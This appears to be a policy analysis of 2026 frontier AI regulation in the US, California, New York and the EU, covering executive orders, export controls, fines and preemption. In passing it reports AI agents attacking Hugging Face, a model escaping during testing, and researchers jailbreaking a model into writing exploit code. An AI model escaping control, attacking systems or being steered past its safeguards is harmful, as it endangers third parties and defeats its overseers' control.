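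Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* adds that limits on releasing and exporting American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad. This seems right for at least some customers. A foreign bank that has suddenly lost access to an American model has good reason to choose an open-weight Chinese one, because no one else can switch off a copy running on the bank's own machines.

The best argument for lighter rules is that delay also hurts defenders. While a model is under review, a software company can't use it to search its own code for security flaws. If attackers already have something nearly as good, the review leaves the company worse off. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI similarly objected that government control of access keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses.

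### The case for stricter rules

Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that the race between developers harms the public, and that only legal liability and regulation can change this. A company that releases a model a month early keeps the extra revenue, but if criminals use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital pays for the damage. Without liability or regulation, the company will take more risk than the hospital would accept.

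There is some evidence that this happens. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that executives had called for faster testing.

Many people in Trump's own party also support stricter rules. In May his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters asked him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79 percent favored testing before release and 87 percent favored letting the government block models that threaten national security. Few people would say they oppose blocking a threat to national security, so the poll is better evidence that Republicans accept some regulation than that they would accept a 90-day delay.

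In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Much of the disagreement is about how soon attackers would get the same capabilities anyway. If they would have them within a few months, a review can't prevent the danger and only gives people time to patch software. A short review is then enough, if defenders get access quickly. If a model can do something that no rival will match for years, a long delay or an outright block is easier to justify. None of these measures helps much when a model escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, because the harm comes before anyone has planned a release.

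### From 90 days to 30

The White House's May draft would have let developers give the government access to a covered frontier model up to 90 days before its release to other trusted partners. Some of the companies in the talks wanted 14 days, according to a CNN report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

Trump called off the signing on May 21 while some guests were still traveling to Washington. Kahn reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all phoned him to object, although Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the voluntary review. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, some accounts instead said he called it off because the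 top chief executives couldn't come and planned to send deputies.

Trump signed the order in private on June 2, with the review cut to a maximum of 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing this as the AI industry's latest victory. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, thought the victory was minor and that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war". Officials would still set the standard for a covered model and help choose its first users, and companies still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

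Cooksey's reading fits the two texts better. The only notable difference BGR found, besides the shorter review, was that agencies now had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST, while the draft had named only NIST's director.

The May draft already contained the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement, in exactly the words Trump later signed, so the clause was not a late concession to industry. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* presents the clause and the shorter review as signs of a lighter touch than in earlier drafts, but Sacks had feared a licensing system even though the draft he saw included that clause.

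His fear was reasonable, because the clause is narrow. It prevents anyone from reading section 3 of the White House order as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. It doesn't stop an agency from using powers Congress has given it elsewhere, which section 5 expressly preserves. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, favors stricter rules and describes the government's benchmark as the scaffolding of a mandatory system that the same section then disclaims.

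### The export controls of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

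Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic disputed that the Amazon technique revealed anything special. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but government researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

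If Anthropic is right, the controls took a useful model away from defenders without denying attackers anything. The government does not appear to have published an analysis that would let outsiders judge this claim. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing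 power for official research, and to take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model to a small group of partners on June 26. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

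Critics see this as the result of what had just happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls an implicit threat to every later frontier model. The timing supports that view, and so does OpenAI's evident reluctance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". But a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said OpenAI was already working with officials on the release when Anthropic withdrew its models. Without the pressure, OpenAI would probably still have accepted some delay, but it is less likely to have let officials vet individual customers.

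The restriction lasted less than two weeks and was a minor inconvenience for most customers. But the rest of the industry was worried because officials had decided when and to whom a company could sell its product, under a framework they did not finish until August.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

People who disagree about most of AI policy, from the Center for American Progress on the left to the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, have called the result a licensing system. The latter's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary" system whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the GPT-5.6 request as evidence that officials had a policy for the whole industry rather than just singling out Anthropic. Lutnick himself wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze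 and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

| Usual feature of a licensing system | US practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company must get permission first | No general rule requires it, but officials limited access to three models |
| The government publishes its standards | No |
| Officials must decide by a deadline | Up to 30 days under the order; none for the export controls |
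| A company can appeal | The order gives it no enforceable rights; it could challenge export controls in court |
| The government can punish those who go ahead | It can restrict access to the model afterward |

The administration says that the program is voluntary and that the export controls were a separate response to a specific risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the controls before a House committee in July. He testified that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not because of a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler acknowledged that the letter had not gone through interagency review but said none was required.

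But when a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This makes the distinction hard to maintain, because a developer may skip the review, but the official who controls exports has indicated that he could then restrict its models.

The law still requires no license, and a company with an unremarkable model can release it without asking permission. For the few developers at the frontier, however, the system now works much like licensing, with fewer protections than applicants for drug approvals or bank charters have. A statute with published criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal would probably burden these companies less than the current system, even though it would be binding. The risk, which Sacks foresaw, is that later officials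 would stretch the criteria. Congress could limit that risk by making the power expire unless lawmakers vote to renew it.

### The legal authority for the controls

The June 12 letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the department's export regulations, lets it inform a company that it needs a license because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

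The second provision fits the letter poorly because it covers a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's restriction applied to foreign nationals from every country. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic, for example, also needed a license.

A more basic problem is whether using a model is an export at all. A lawyer in Toronto who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Supporters of the pending Remote Access Security Act want to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests they think it lacks that authority now.

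The government's best reply may be that access to a model gradually transfers its technology if a foreign company can copy the model's abilities by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. The essay calls the legal basis novel and uncertain.

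A court may never decide whether the department had the power to issue the directive. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, which allowed it to argue that the case was moot. Developers therefore have to plan for such controls without knowing whether the department can legally impose them.

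Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which the department would first identify the technical features that concern it, then publish a temporary control that lists them and applies to every developer. This would be, in effect, a public capability threshold. It would still need a sound legal basis, but companies could read it before training a model.

### Fines and enforcement

Maximum fines differ far more between the EU and the two states than the underlying duties do.

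| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can be fined | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
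| Enforceable since | January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
| Action so far | No known penalty under SB 53 | None possible yet | Formal requests for information; no known fine |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation, or 0.01 percent of revenue, in California. California can't fine a start-up with $50 million in revenue under these provisions, while the EU's fixed maximum of €15 million would be roughly a third of its revenue. Article 101 of the AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, so the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a paperwork error.

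California's fine is too small to influence a company much on its own. If a company gains $82 million by launching a month early and has a one-in-four chance of paying $1 million for something it concealed, its expected penalty is $250,000. The state could count several violations, but at the same odds it would take more than 300, each carrying the full fine, for the expected penalty to cancel the gain. Bad publicity, an investigation or a damages claim is more likely to influence the company's decision.

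The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack show that general liability law is currently a larger threat to developers than frontier AI law, and harder to plan for. California's Attorney General based his November suit against OpenAI on older laws, although SB 53 was already in force. Before that, a nonprofit and a law firm had filed a class action in San Francisco under California's computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI can't use its agents' autonomy as a defense, and cite the state's frontier AI act in support, according to Duball. Anthropic told investors in September that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

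The European Commission can fine a provider for breaking the main duties, withholding documents, or refusing access to a model. The requests for information it sent in August are a normal first step, so the absence of fines after four months isn't evidence of weak enforcement.

### What compliance costs

The most-quoted European estimate of compliance costs concerns a different part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk AI. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that complying with the proposed rules would cost about €29,000 a year for each system. They estimated the hours of work each duty would take and multiplied them by a standard wage. The Center for Data Innovation then used the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years for the whole European economy, and some of the researchers objected to how it had used their figures. A total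 like that depends heavily on the assumed number of covered systems.

The same method gives a rough idea of the cost for frontier developers, where the number of covered companies is small and the main uncertainty is how many people each one needs. Suppose that full compliance takes ten specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, and $2 million in outside evaluations:

10 × $300,000 + $2,000,000 = $5 million a year

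That is 0.05 percent of revenue for the company with $10 billion and 10 percent for the start-up with $50 million. If the start-up needs one employee to meet California's basic duties, it spends 0.6 percent of its revenue on compliance there. Compliance is mostly a fixed cost, so it is a heavy burden for small developers but hardly affects large ones. These staffing figures are illustrative, but doubling them would not change the pattern.

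The American state thresholds spare small firms because few companies can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and those that can are exempt from the expensive duties if their revenue is below $500 million. The EU's threshold spares fewer because a venture-backed start-up could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP and would then have the same main duties as Google.

Stan says the secrecy of the US framework gives incumbents an advantage. A small developer that hasn't seen the text might spend more on lawyers to find out whether the framework applies than on following it.

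Thresholds also don't protect the small firms that build on large models. Legion LegalTech had not trained a frontier model and had no duties under any of these laws, but it lost access to Fable on June 12 along with everyone else. For most small companies, losing access to a model is probably a bigger risk than the cost of compliance. They can reduce that risk by making their products work with a second model, though this takes time and money.

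### The EU's simplification package

The EU has also tried to reduce the burden on its companies. Its Digital Omnibus of July 2026 mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It gave providers of general-purpose models much less relief. Their duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule.

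The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would also have made the AI Office the supervisor of AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would have been simpler for a company that develops both a model and a chatbot, because one regulator could have examined them together, without national authorities supervising the chatbot separately. The proposal wouldn't have removed any of the duties that apply to the model.

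It was sensible to stop there. European companies had complained mostly about the high-risk rules, for which many technical standards weren't ready. The model rules affect far fewer companies, most of which had already done much of the work needed to comply.

### One national rule or many

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. If Congress passed a national AI law with a strong preemption clause, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could immediately lose most of their force.

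Trump has been trying to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when he signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. Sacks said that the states were creating a "patchwork of 50 different" regimes that could stifle innovation, according to AlterNet's *Trump targets 'wrong villain'*. The resulting recommendations, issued in March 2026, were that Congress should preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*, create no new AI regulator.

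The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies is weaker for frontier models than for other uses of AI. Only California and New York have frontier laws of this kind, and New York rewrote its law in March to copy most of California's definitions. A developer still has to meet different reporting deadlines, but it can write one safety framework for both states. States are regulating more actively, and less uniformly, in areas such as chatbots and automated decisions about individuals, so a company that offers a chatbot in many states has a much stronger complaint.

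Congress could also choose a federal minimum that states may exceed. This would guarantee some protection everywhere, but developers would still face different rules in different states. A federal maximum gives them a single rule, but if Congress sets it badly, no state can correct the mistake.

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and Congress could renew the preemption. In return, frontier laboratories would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies covered. The draft would also extend the 2015 Sharing Act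 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

The threshold for coverage matters more when a federal law also preempts state rules. Suppose Congress required audits only of those four companies but suspended state laws for every developer. A fifth company that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would be freed from its duties under California and New York law without taking on any federal ones. Congress could avoid this gap by preempting state law only for the companies that the federal law covers.

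Exchanging state laws for federal audits isn't obviously a bad trade. Neither state requires outside audits, and a federal auditor could examine national security risks that state officials aren't equipped to judge. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Two other proposals, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, deal with the government's power to restrict a model. The Center for American Progress considers them early attempts that need more work.

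None of these proposals became law before the November midterms. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before then concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the ideas in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by the pace of the technology. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

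The Democrats' gains have made Congress more likely to support stricter rules, but those rules may not become law because Trump opposes AI legislation that goes beyond preempting state laws and can veto it. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks the veto threat could produce a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight.

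A deal is possible because Trump needs Congress to preempt the states, and Democrats need his signature for binding duties on developers. The three-year limit in the Obernolte-Trahan draft would make a deal easier to accept, since states could enforce their laws again if the federal system failed. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.
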